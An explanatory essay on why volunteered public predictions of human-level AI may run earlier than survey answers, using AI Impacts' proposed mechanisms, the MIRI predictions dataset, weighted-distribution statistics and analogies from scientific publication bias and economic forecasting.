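# Publication bias toward short AI timelines: why public predictions may be earlier than survey answers

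## What is claimed, and the terms it uses

Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, publicly predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that forecast as missed. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2042, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

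That comparison rests on one businessman and on two events that are defined differently, but AI Impacts found a gap in the same direction in older collections of forecasts. People who volunteer predictions tend to give somewhat earlier dates than people who answer a researcher's question. Part of the reason may be that people who expect AI soon have more reason to speak, find a publisher more easily and are more likely to end up on a list of predictions. This distortion is called publication bias, a term from the sciences, where journals have long preferred striking results to dull ones. Applied to AI, it means the part of the difference between recorded predictions and the whole group's beliefs that arises because the date a person expects affects whether their prediction is recorded.

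AI Impacts (2015) made this claim in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, a short web page from May 2015, last updated in September 2017. The group argued that predictions of early dates enter the public record more often than predictions of late ones, and that this moves the median by less than a decade, "at a very rough estimate" based on comparing survey medians with public statements. In August 2012, a reader commenting on *AI timeline predictions* (2012), a blog post by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, had already suggested separating volunteered predictions from survey answers, because people who believe the date is near are more likely to think the subject worth raising in public.

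AI Impacts proposed five mechanisms:

- People tend to state views that they think others do not hold, which favours very early and very late dates alike.
- People worry more about near events, so those who expect AI soon talk about it more, and publishers probably prefer the more worrying claims.
- Compilers write down "AI will arrive by 2050" as a prediction and skip "AI will not have arrived by 2050", which is a reverse prediction.
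- People who expect no AI by the year under discussion often never mention it, which leaves compilers nothing to write down.
- People who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field and so to count as experts.

Only the first of these mechanisms can favour late dates, and then only extreme ones; AI Impacts knew of no other compelling reason for late predictions to get more publicity. Surveys of AI researchers share the selection bias from optimistic experts with public statements, because the people surveyed have already chosen the field. Comparing surveys with statements therefore cannot reveal this bias, and the figure of less than a decade leaves it out. AI Impacts guessed in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that this effect alone might amount to decades.

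### Years, probabilities and "optimism"

An AI timeline is a person's expectation of when a stated level of AI will arrive. "Human-level AI" is a loose label for that level, and two predictions can differ by decades because they define it differently, even if the people making them agree about the pace of progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. They gave a similar-sounding milestone, the full automation of all occupations, a 50% chance only by 2116.

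A timeline can be given as a single year or as a set of probabilities by year, and a single year leaves out most of the information. The same 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2027. Someone with those odds could honestly tell a journalist that it might happen by 2027 and tell a pollster 2047. Forecasters usually quote the median date. For one person, this is the year by which they give a 50% chance of arrival, and for a group, it is the middle one of its members' dates. Some forecasters instead quote the mode, the single most likely year, which can fall well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The scenario *AI 2027*, for example, followed its writers' modal forecast, and several newspapers later compared that mode with the output of a newer model run on median settings. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our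 AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* called the comparison wrong but acknowledged that the group had not displayed its old medians prominently.

Survey medians also need some construction. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported forecasts from 296 machine-learning researchers, most of them given in late 2019. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Some respondents gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years, and others gave the number of years until it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Zhang and colleagues fitted a rising curve to each person's three answers and combined the curves. The combined curve crossed 50% in 2060, giving a median of 2060. Adamczewski (2024) points out in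 *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the combining involve judgement calls. For instance, the curves that Zhang and colleagues used always climb to 100% eventually, which misrepresents anyone who thinks human-level AI may never come.

The wording of the question mattered even more. Zhang and colleagues asked some people for a number of years and others for a probability, and the first group gave timelines 57% shorter. Someone with a settled timeline should answer both questions consistently. Many respondents evidently don't have one, so even an anonymous, sincere survey answer is only rough evidence of what a person believes.

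In the older literature, "optimistic" usually describes someone who expects AI early, whether or not they would welcome it. Zhang and colleagues use the word in that sense for progress and, in the same abstract, for the view that human-level AI will be good for society. A person can hold either view without the other. AI Impacts' second mechanism depends on people who expect AI soon being *more* concerned about it, and many of them would count as "optimists" in the first sense while expecting AI to turn out badly. The terms "early" and "late" avoid this ambiguity.

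### Two kinds of record

A public statement is a prediction that someone volunteers under their own name, in a book, article, interview, post or speech. A survey answer is a response to a researcher's question, usually asked alongside other questions and usually recorded without the respondent's name. By 2018 AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions "of varying levels of quality", from single remarks to large surveys, and Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys on AI timelines, the first from 1972. "Survey" is a broad term here. The surveys in AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* include a blogger's poll of his readers and one that drew on 26 technologists.

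AI Impacts gave several reasons to expect less publication bias in surveys. Answering is the default once a survey has started, so respondents don't need a striking opinion to have a reason to give it. People mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions, and the timeline question is only one of many. Answering a survey takes little effort, whereas writing a book makes sense mainly for someone with a message to promote. Anonymity removes the reward for being publicly associated with a striking view. A larger share of people also answer surveys than volunteer predictions in prominent places, which limits how selective the sample can be.

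These are good reasons, though the "larger share" is still not large. For its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analyzed 1,580 of them. It chose whom to invite from papers at six leading venues, and Portfolio relays AI Impacts' warning that this probably under-represents researchers at the frontier AI companies, who publish less and less there. If those researchers expect AI earlier than their academic colleagues do, the survey median is later than the median for the whole field. The gap between Musk's date and 2042 would then be partly due to who was missing from the survey. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey had a 20% response rate, also found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia, though they saw no worrying level of response bias overall.

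A collection of public statements depends on the compiler's choices as well as the speakers'. In a discussion of *Timelines to transformative AI*, a collection of personal forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum, its compiler described starting from a list of well-known people and looking for recent predictions by each, though many had made none. The results leaned heavily in one direction. The compiler suspected that the method had favoured people with short timelines, and looked for the economist Robin Hanson's views to fill the gap.

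### The MIRI dataset

Most of the early evidence on publication bias comes from one collection of statements. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled it for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), through a systematic literature search, and Kaj Sotala categorised the entries. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) describes 257 predictions from the 1950s onwards, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong counted 62 of those 95 as coming from people with relevant expertise and 33 from journalists, writers and other amateurs.

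Very few of the 95 predictions included a probability, so Armstrong had to convert loose remarks into years. He published his rules with the data in *AI timeline prediction data*. He used the midpoint of a range, the stated year when the speaker gave 50% odds, and the median expert's estimate when the source was a group. If someone had given a date only for a lesser or greater kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He relied on his own judgement to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years". The list includes Armstrong's own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

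The collection includes only predictions that give a date. It contains no forecast of more than fifty years made before the 1990s, and Armstrong thought this was partly an artefact, because many sceptics in the early days of computing said that AI was impossible and so were left out. Any median for that period therefore omits the most doubtful people.

AI Impacts then revised the data, as described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey summaries recorded as single predictions, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that were not about general AI, and some data whose collection looked too biased to correct. It also added a few predictions missing from the original. These changes reduced the dataset from 95 entries to 65. With predictions dated by Armstrong and Sotala's method, the median stayed at 2030, while the mean moved from 2040 to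 2046 because of a few extreme values.

AI Impacts also replaced the single date with two. One is the earliest year at which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist, and the other is the latest year at which a statement implies that it is less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives 2080 for the second and nothing for the first. The medians were 2037 for "more likely than not" and 2033 for "less likely than not". Either date can differ from the one a person actually expects. If an interviewer asks someone who expects AI in 2020 whether it will exist by 2060, the person will say yes, and 2060 is recorded as the earliest year. The median date these people expected is therefore probably somewhat earlier than 2037.

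### Three gaps

When a public prediction looks too early, three things may have gone wrong. A hypothetical field of five researchers, three of whom speak publicly, can illustrate them.

| Researcher | Median date they believe | Date they give in public |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2030 |
| Ben | 2035 | 2032 |
| Carla | 2045 | 2045 |
| Dev | 2060 | none |
| Eva | 2080 | none |

The group's median belief is 2045, but the median among Ana, Ben and Carla, the three who announce their predictions, is 2035. The ten-year difference is publication bias. It arises without anyone lying, because Dev and Eva had nothing they thought worth announcing.

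Ben is raising money for a company, and he gives a date three years earlier than the one he believes. This is exaggeration, a gap between what a speaker says and what they believe, and it moves the recorded median from 2035 to 2032. In principle, the opposite can also happen. Someone who privately expects AI in 2030 might say 2040 to avoid sounding like a crank. An honest survey of all five people would find a median of 2045, so anyone comparing it with the public record would see a 13-year gap and could easily attribute all of it to publication bias. AI Impacts wrote in 2015 that it knew of no other reason why dates in surveys and statements would differ in how early they are. Exaggeration is another reason, and AI Impacts' estimate includes any exaggeration in the MIRI statements.

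Separating the two takes evidence about what speakers privately think, which is scarce. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of surveyed staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. This makes it harder to dismiss the company's bold public forecasts as mere salesmanship. The evidence is indirect, though, because the company studied its own employees and their answers cannot settle what its executives believe.

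If human-level AI arrives in 2036, the group's median belief of 2045 will have been nine years late and the public record's median of 2032 only four years early. The record would then be the better guide, even though it misrepresented the group, partly through a deliberate exaggeration. If AI arrives in 2055 instead, the record will have been off by 23 years and the group by ten. When the record has median R and the group has a later median B, the record is closer if the true date falls before the midpoint, (R + B)/2, which here is the middle of 2038. Bias and accuracy are therefore separate questions, and finding publication bias does not by itself show which way to correct a forecast of the actual date.

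Something like the first outcome seems to have happened recently, at least for short-term forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and judged that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders mostly expected progress slightly too early, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 an AI appeared to do so, although the proof still awaits formal validation.

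Todd's comparison covers benchmarks, revenue and mathematics over a year and a half, so it doesn't settle who is right about human-level AI. AI Forecast Ledger makes public predictions look much less accurate, counting only one of five settled forecasts as correct. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two score forecasts. The Ledger grades a forecast against its deadline, while Todd mostly measures how far off it was, so a prediction that comes true eight months late fails the Ledger's test but does rather well on Todd's. The Ledger's 11 entries are also a poor sample of what people in the field expect, because it logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI".

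## How selective speaking moves the median date

The five-person example fixed in advance who would speak. A larger example shows how selective speaking has to be before it moves the median date. Suppose that a field has 200 researchers split among four expected dates for human-level AI, and that those with earlier dates are more likely to state them publicly.

| Expected arrival | Researchers | Chance of speaking | Speakers |
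|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| 20 years | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| 40 years | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| 80 years | 50 | 10% | 5 |

Half of the 200 expect AI within 20 years and half expect it in 40 or more, so the group's median is the midpoint, 30 years. The median of the 50 who spoke publicly is 20 years, ten years earlier than the whole group's, even though every speaker gave the date they believe. The mean also falls, from 37.5 years to 26.

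These numbers are only an illustration, and the size of the gap depends partly on how coarse they are (nobody in the example field expects AI in 30 years). The median moves because people's chances of speaking differ, here in the ratio 4:3:2:1, not because three quarters of the field stays silent. If everyone became half as likely to speak, the record would shrink to about 25 people but keep the same median. If all 200 had the same 25% chance of speaking, the record would match the group, apart from random variation.

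### The three filters

Write f(t) for the share of the field that expects AI t years from now (or the density, if dates vary continuously), and w(t) for the speaking probability of someone with that date. The share of recorded predictions that give t years is then

g(t) = w(t) f(t) / E[w]

where E[w] is the average speaking probability across the field, 25% in the example. Dividing by it only makes the shares add up to 100%.

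Statisticians call g a weighted distribution. *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment* (Rao, 1984) gives an example from ancient graves, where researchers could measure a skull's capacity only if it had survived whole. If large skulls break more often, the average capacity of the whole skulls understates the average for all skulls. Researchers estimated the capacity of the broken skulls from whatever length, breadth and height they could still measure, and in at least two collections these estimates were larger than the capacities of the whole skulls. The same approach could in principle be used to estimate the dates of AI researchers who stay silent, based on their views on related questions. It would assume that those views and dates are related in the same way among silent people as among speakers.

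For public predictions, w(t) is the product of three probabilities: that the person speaks, that someone publishes what they said, and that someone records it as a prediction once it is published. Because the probabilities multiply, a mild preference for short timelines at each of these filters can produce a strong one overall. In the table, a person who expects AI in 10 years is twice as likely to be recorded as a person who expects it in 40, and a 26% advantage at each filter is enough to cause this. The last filter may have several layers. AI Impacts noted that predictions can reach a compiler through other people, who have already decided what counts as a prediction.

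The published record alone does not show at which stage the missing work was filtered out. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, could investigate this in their own field because they followed 221 survey experiments from a single research programme, including the unpublished ones. Roughly 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results (where most or all of the hypotheses failed). Most of the difference arose before any editor saw a paper, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the result had no significant relationship with publication.

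Researchers may not submit a result if they expect journals to reject it. Franco and colleagues classified 26 detailed emails from researchers who had dropped a null result, and 15 of them had believed that it stood no chance of publication. A late AI prediction could disappear in the same way. A researcher who assumes that no magazine wants an article arguing that AI is 80 years away never offers one, and someone who went through the magazine's rejections would find no bias.

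A second formula follows from the first and gives the shift in the mean for any pattern of beliefs and speaking probabilities:

mean of the record − mean of the group = Cov(t, w) / E[w]

The covariance, Cov(t, w), measures how dates and speaking probabilities vary together across the field. It is negative when people with later dates tend to speak less. In the table it is −2.875, and dividing by 0.25 gives −11.5 years, which is the drop from 37.5 to 26. Publication bias requires people to disagree about the date, because if everyone expects the same one, the covariance is zero however few of them speak.

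The covariance can be negative even when nobody's date affects whether they speak. Suppose company researchers are better known than academics, so journalists call them more often, and they also happen to expect AI sooner. The record will then be early. In Rao's formula for such indirect selection, each date is weighted by the average speaking probability of the people who hold it, whatever that probability depends on. This is not publication bias in the sense used here, since a company researcher with a late date would get as many calls as one with an early date. Separating the two effects requires comparing people in similar positions.

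### Two models of a whole field

Two standard distributions give simple results for a continuous range of dates, which is more realistic than four equal groups. Their parameters here are again illustrations, not estimates.

In the first model, dates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The speaking probability falls exponentially with the date, in proportion to exp(−t/T), so someone whose date is T years later than a colleague's is 37% as likely to speak. Multiplying the bell curve by this weight gives an expression with the exponent

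−(t − μ)² / (2σ²) − t/T

and completing the square turns that into

−(t − (μ − σ²/T))² / (2σ²) + a constant.

This is the same bell curve moved earlier by σ²/T, so its median moves by the same amount. With a standard deviation σ of 15 years and T = 30 years, the shift is 225/30, or 7.5 years.

Mild selectivity is enough to produce this 7.5-year shift. With T = 30, a person whose date is ten years later than a colleague's is only 28% less likely to speak, and neither of them would be likely to notice the difference. The amount of disagreement matters more than T because the formula squares the standard deviation. Doubling T, so that the probability of speaking falls half as fast, halves the shift to 3.75 years, while halving the standard deviation cuts it to less than two years.

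The first model becomes implausible when timelines are short. Its shift does not depend on μ, so the bias is 7.5 years whether the field expects AI in about 10 years or in 60. A bell curve centred on 10 years with a standard deviation of 15 also implies that a quarter of the field thinks AI has already arrived.

The second model avoids this by working in proportions. The logarithm of t follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, which makes t lognormal, and the speaking probability is proportional to t^(−k). Since t^(−k) equals exp(−k ln t), this is the first model again, with ln t in place of t and 1/k in place of T. The mean of the logarithm falls by k s², so the median in years is multiplied by

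exp(−k s²).

The rule is standard. *Size bias for one and all* (2013) covers the case where the weight is proportional to t, and Hegyi's *Asymptotic multiplicity scaling* uses other powers to describe how many particles a collision produces.

If s = 0.8, about two thirds of the field have timelines within a factor of 2.2 of the median. If k = 0.5, someone with a timeline twice as long is 29% less likely to speak. With these values, the multiplier is exp(−0.32), or about 0.73, so a group median of 30 years becomes 21.8 years in the record, and a median of 10 years becomes 7.3.

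The record is 27% too early in both cases, which is 8.2 years in the first and 2.7 in the second. If everyone's timelines shortened, the bias in years would shrink even if people spoke as selectively as before. The bias of less than a decade that AI Impacts estimated in 2015 may therefore not apply to a field that now expects AI much sooner. Scaling that estimate down with the median isn't reliable either, because the calculation holds s fixed, and opinions may spread out as the median falls. If s rose to 1.2 in the field with the 10-year median, the median in the record would be 4.9 years, and the bias would again exceed five years.

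The direction of the bias does not depend on either model. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (Arratia and Goldstein, 2010) uses an inequality due to Chebyshev to show that weighting by size shifts a whole distribution upwards. The same inequality, reversed, applies whenever the probability of speaking never rises as the predicted date gets later. For any year, the share of recorded predictions that put AI before it is then at least as large as the share of the whole group that does, so the median cannot move later. This is no longer guaranteed if the probability of speaking rises again for very late dates, as it would if people with extreme views in either direction were more likely to speak.

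### People who repeat themselves

The reasoning so far counts each speaker once, but a list of statements counts people as often as they appear on it. Arratia and Goldstein explain the effect with an example in which 100 students eat in a cafeteria, 20 of them alone, 30 in pairs, 30 in threes and 20 in fours. If an interviewer asks every student how many people sat at their table, 20% will answer "one", although 20 of the 50 tables, or 40%, had one person at them. The students' answers overstate the share of large tables because they count each table once for every student who sat there.

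Similarly, someone who gives one date in four interviews can appear four times in a list. The formula for g(t) still works if w(t) is the expected number of recorded statements per person. That number can exceed 1, but Rao allows any non-negative weight. Suppose that each of the 20 speakers who expect AI in 10 years says so twice, while the other 30 speak once. The list then has 70 statements, of which 40 say 10 years. Its median falls from 20 years to 10, although the speakers and their views are the same.

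Counting each person once fixes only part of the problem, because people who speak often are also more likely to get onto a list. If a compiler has an independent 10% chance of finding each statement, someone who spoke once has a 10% chance of being on the list and someone who spoke five times has a 41% chance, even after duplicates are removed.

### File drawers and replications

In science, too, nobody can see the results that went unpublished. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes the extreme case, in which journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95%, which found nothing significant, sit in researchers' file drawers. No one could count the unpublished studies, so Rosenthal calculated how many there could be before a published conclusion no longer held. A similar calculation for the 50 speakers in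 the table shows that adding only 21 silent colleagues, all with dates of 40 years or more, would move the median from 20 years to 40.

A calculation like this shows how fragile a conclusion is, but not how many studies are missing. *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019) gives a way to measure the selection. Its model has the same form as the formula for g(t). The distribution of published results is the distribution of all results, weighted by the probability of publication. That probability combines the decisions of researchers and journals without separating them. In the paper's worked example, a journal publishes every statistically significant result and one in ten of the rest, so the published results overstate the size of the effects.

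To estimate real publication probabilities, Andrews and Kasy used systematic replications, in which other researchers repeat a set of published experiments and report every outcome. If publication did not depend on results, and the original and repeat experiments were the same size, significant originals with insignificant replications would be as common as the reverse. An excess of significant originals therefore measures how strongly publication favoured them. They found that significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones, a much larger advantage than the 4:1 in the table.

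The method works because the outcome of a replication has no influence on whether anyone reports it. Andrews and Kasy warn that it may fail if replications reach print only when they "debunk" the original. A survey plays the same part for AI timelines, because the researcher running it writes down an answer of 80 years as readily as an answer of 10. Given a survey and a public record of the same population, with the same definition of AI, one can divide the second by the first at each date:

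w(t) is proportional to g(t) / f(t)

In the example, a survey of the whole field would find 25% of people at each date, while the record has 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, in proportion to the speaking probabilities in the table.

Public predictions alone cannot show how selectively people speak, because the same 50 predictions could have come from a field of only 50 people, all of whom speak and most of whom expect AI early. Published experiments contain some evidence of selection. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, an earlier draft of the same paper, explain that a sudden jump in the number of results just past the threshold for significance indicates selection. AI predictions have no such threshold, so outside evidence from surveys is more important.

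Replications repeat only published studies, so their nearest equivalent would be to ask people who have made public predictions for their dates in private. That would expose exaggeration like Ben's but reveal nothing about Dev and Eva, who never spoke. A survey of the whole field is closer to another case in Andrews and Kasy's 2017 draft, where they suppose that one can also see the results of unpublished studies. If respondents gave their dates and said whether they had ever given them in public, the survey would show the actual speaking probability at each date, such as 20 out of 50, and not just the ratios. Knowing only how many people had stayed silent, perhaps from a conference's membership list, would give the average speaking probability but not how it varied with the date.

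Once the ratios are known, weighting each recorded prediction by 1/w(t) undoes the selection. The five people who said 80 years then count for as much as the 20 who said 10, which restores the group's even split. This fails for any view with a speaking probability of zero. Rao mentions couples who both carry a gene for albinism but have no albino children, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from other families. Likewise, a list of dated predictions has no entry for people who think human-level AI will never come, so no weight can restore them.

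Survey respondents also select themselves to some extent. If v(t) is the probability that someone with date t answers, comparing the record with the survey gives w(t)/v(t) instead of w(t). In the lognormal example with the 30-year median, suppose that willingness to answer falls slightly as dates get later, in proportion to t^(−0.1). The survey median would then be 28.1 years, and the gap between the survey and the record would be 6.4 years instead of 8.2, which would understate the bias by about a fifth. The comparison would overstate the bias if the survey mainly missed people with early dates, as the December 2024 survey may have done.

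## Stating views that others do not seem to hold

The first of AI Impacts' five mechanisms is that people seldom announce what they think everyone already believes, whether about AI or anything else. AI Impacts gave the example that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably doesn't reflect what most people think. Believers have more reason than skeptics to write about homeopathy, because they think they have something new to tell readers.

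Applied to AI, the argument has two premises. First, people are more likely to state a belief if they think others do not hold it. Second, many predictions appear in books and articles meant to surprise readers, and few come from people whose job is to report forecasts however distant the date. If both are true, people with unusual timelines are more likely to publish them, so the record contains too many very early and very late dates. The argument needs a further premise to show that the record is too early overall.

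### Leaving out the ordinary

The homeopathy example is weak evidence because a page denying that homeopathy works may well contain the words "homeopathy works", sellers of remedies have a commercial reason to write pages, and sceptics can use many other phrases. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme describe a similar problem with software that extracts general knowledge from text. It produced 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. They pointed out that the software might produce the second claim by misreading a sentence that denied it.

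Their word counts are better evidence that people leave out ordinary things. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". Writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and over 100,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

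Gordon and Van Durme explained this partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should give as much information as their listeners need and no more. But people also report unsurprising things that they value, and they leave out unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. This complicates the case of AI, because the date of human-level AI matters enough to many readers that even an ordinary prediction may be worth printing. A prediction of AI in 2300 would be unusual, but it would give them little to act on.

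The predictions people report also vary by type of publication. Groups such as the AI Futures Project now publish revised forecasts whether their dates move earlier or later, so the premise that predictions come from publications that need to be surprising is weaker than it was in 2015.

A larger difference is that nearly everyone knows that people breathe, but nobody knows exactly what everyone else thinks about AI. So speakers have to guess what their audience expects, and the direction of the bias depends on that guess.

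### Which way the median moves

Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly among five predicted dates. A researcher whose date matches the audience's has a 10% chance of speaking, and that chance rises by ten percentage points for every ten years between the two dates.

| Expected arrival | Researchers | Speakers if the audience expects 30 years | Speakers if it expects 50 years | Speakers if it expects 10 years |
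|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 years | 20 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 30 years | 20 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 years | 20 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 50 years | 20 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| **Median** | **30 years** | **30 years** | **20 years** | **40 years** |

When the audience expects AI in 30 years, which is the field's median, the record has the same median but a wider spread. Only two of the 22 speakers hold the middle view, and 12 hold one of the two extreme ones. The record is ten years too early if the audience expects AI in 50 years, and ten years too late if it expects AI in 10.

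The neutral case also depends on timelines in the field being distributed symmetrically. Actual timelines tend to have a long tail of late dates. If the median is 30 years, nobody who thinks AI is still to come can predict a date more than 30 years earlier than the median, but some people will predict one 100 years later. If readers find a date more surprising the more years it lies from their own, the late tail will surprise them more and the record will shift *later*. If they judge by proportion, so that 15 years and 60 years are equally surprising to someone who expects 30, the record will have the same median as the lognormal field in the previous section.

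The public record will therefore be early only if the audience expects AI later than the field does, or if people with very late views do not express them as dates. The second certainly happens. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funding organisation, found a 1977 article in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, said that he believed it would take "five to 500 years". That range is a sensible way to express great uncertainty, but it is nearly useless to someone compiling a list of years. Armstrong's midpoint rule would turn it into a prediction that AI would take about 250 years, which McCarthy never made. Others say "not in my lifetime" or "never", which leaves no year to record.

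If the fifth of the field with the latest dates stays silent, the public record contains only the other 80%. Half of those people, or 40% of the whole field, have dates earlier than the record's median, so the published median is the field's 40th percentile. In the lognormal field with a median of 30 years and s = 0.8, this is 24.5 years, five and a half years earlier than the field's median. In general, if a share d of the field is missing from the late end, the published median is the field's (1 − d)/2 quantile, whether the missing people expected AI in 80 years or 800.

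### When early dates are no longer surprising

If predictions get published because they are surprising, the bias towards early dates should weaken as those dates become commonplace, and reverse once the audience expects AI sooner than the field does. Some publicity in 2025 and 2026 for later dates fits this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a title describing artificial general intelligence (roughly, human-level AI) as "still a decade away". The word "still" makes sense only for an audience that had heard earlier dates. The newspapers that compared *AI 2027*'s modal date with a newer model's median also treated an apparent move to a later date as news.

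A ten-year forecast would have counted as early in 2015. Karpathy's ten-year forecast points to about 2035, roughly seven years before the 2042 median in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, although the two use different definitions. A forecast can be late enough to surprise people who follow AI news and still be earlier than the median researcher's. Even if most published predictions were rebuttals of the earliest ones, they could still suggest that researchers expect earlier dates than they do.

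Two examples also cannot show how often late dates get published, since people remember them for the attention they attracted. A proper test would collect every dated prediction in a fixed set of publications and check, year by year, whether the share of predictions later than the survey median at the time rose as early dates became familiar.

### What people think their peers expect

Two reports from 2025 measured people's guesses about what others expect. Both concerned AI with conscious experience, not human-level AI, and a person can expect one soon but think the other will never exist.

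In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how likely it was that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040. They also asked each participant to guess the median answer of experts in the same field, and based payment partly on the accuracy of these guesses. The 18 specialists in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but their actual median was 50%. At least half of them therefore gave a probability well above the group's average guess. Such an expert could easily think a common view was unusual, and therefore worth stating.

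The seven professional forecasters made the opposite mistake, guessing about 30% when their median was 15%. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics guessed 33%, close to their median of 35%. Caviola and Saad suggested that pressure against stating early dates might make such dates seem rarer than they are. They also suggested that the survey might have attracted more people who expected early dates than participants allowed for. If so, the AI experts may have been right about their field and wrong only about who had answered the survey.

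The larger study, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. It surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. Respondents' guesses about the two groups' median dates tended to be earlier than the actual medians, although both groups guessed their own median accurately when the survey gave a probability and asked for the year. If people think others expect AI sooner than those others really do, people with late dates, rather than early ones, will feel unusual.

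Dreksler and colleagues also found no significant difference between the researchers' and the public's expectations, with both groups giving a median of 2050 for the year by which conscious AI was 50% likely. If the same held for human-level AI, a writer addressing the general public would not have readers who expect it later than the field does. These studies thus give little support to the premise required for the surprise mechanism to produce early dates, although neither tested it on human-level AI.

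### Economists with something to gain from publicity

Economic forecasting offers a more direct test of whether the chance of publicity leads people to say unusual things. Many economists predict the same quantity every year under their employers' names, and some of those employers need publicity more than others.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled forecasters who all have the same information and agree on the odds, but are paid for publicity as well as accuracy. A forecaster who gets the number exactly right earns publicity for the firm, and must share it with everyone else who chose that number. The expected pay for forecasting x is

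base pay − s(μ − x)² + bP f(x)/n(x)

where μ is the average outcome that everyone expects, f(x) is the probability of x, n(x) is the number of forecasters who choose it, and P is the value of the publicity. The weights s and b show how far pay depends on accuracy and on publicity. If only accuracy counts, everyone forecasts μ. If only publicity counts, forecasters move away from crowded numbers until f(x)/n(x) is the same everywhere. With 50 forecasters and a 10% chance of 4% growth, five of them will forecast 4%, even though all 50 agree on the average outcome.

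Laster and colleagues compared 1,197 forecasts of the next year's US economic growth, made between 1976 and 1995. The forecasts came from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that names the firm behind each one. The researchers expected industrial corporations to care most about accuracy, because these companies use forecasts for their own planning, and independent forecasters to gain most from publicity. Independent forecasters differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average, and industrial corporations by 0.37.

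They did not lean in one direction, however. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% when direction was taken into account, so that forecasts above and below the consensus could cancel out. This is the two-sided form of the surprise mechanism, in which forecasts spread out more but their centre stays the same. The consensus was also more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records to compare. If publicity affected AI predictions in the same way, single statements would be poor evidence of what the field believes, but their median would be adequate.

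Reputation also seems to matter. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. He used a *Business Week* survey, and the magazine prints the name and photograph of the economist whose forecast comes closest. Tom Stark repeated the test on the Philadelphia Fed's survey, whose forecasters are anonymous, and reported contradictory results in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997). He attributed the conflict to a difference in the surveys' methods. Anonymity is a plausible explanation, though comparing two different panels cannot isolate its effect.

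All these economists gave a forecast, so their behaviour is evidence about what people say, not about who speaks. In the model of Laster and colleagues, forecasters misreport a belief that they all share, which is like Ben's exaggeration in the five-person example and unlike Dev and Eva's silence. The data cannot establish that real forecasters misreport their beliefs, because independent forecasters may sincerely hold more unusual views. Laster and colleagues called their evidence for strategic behaviour indirect.

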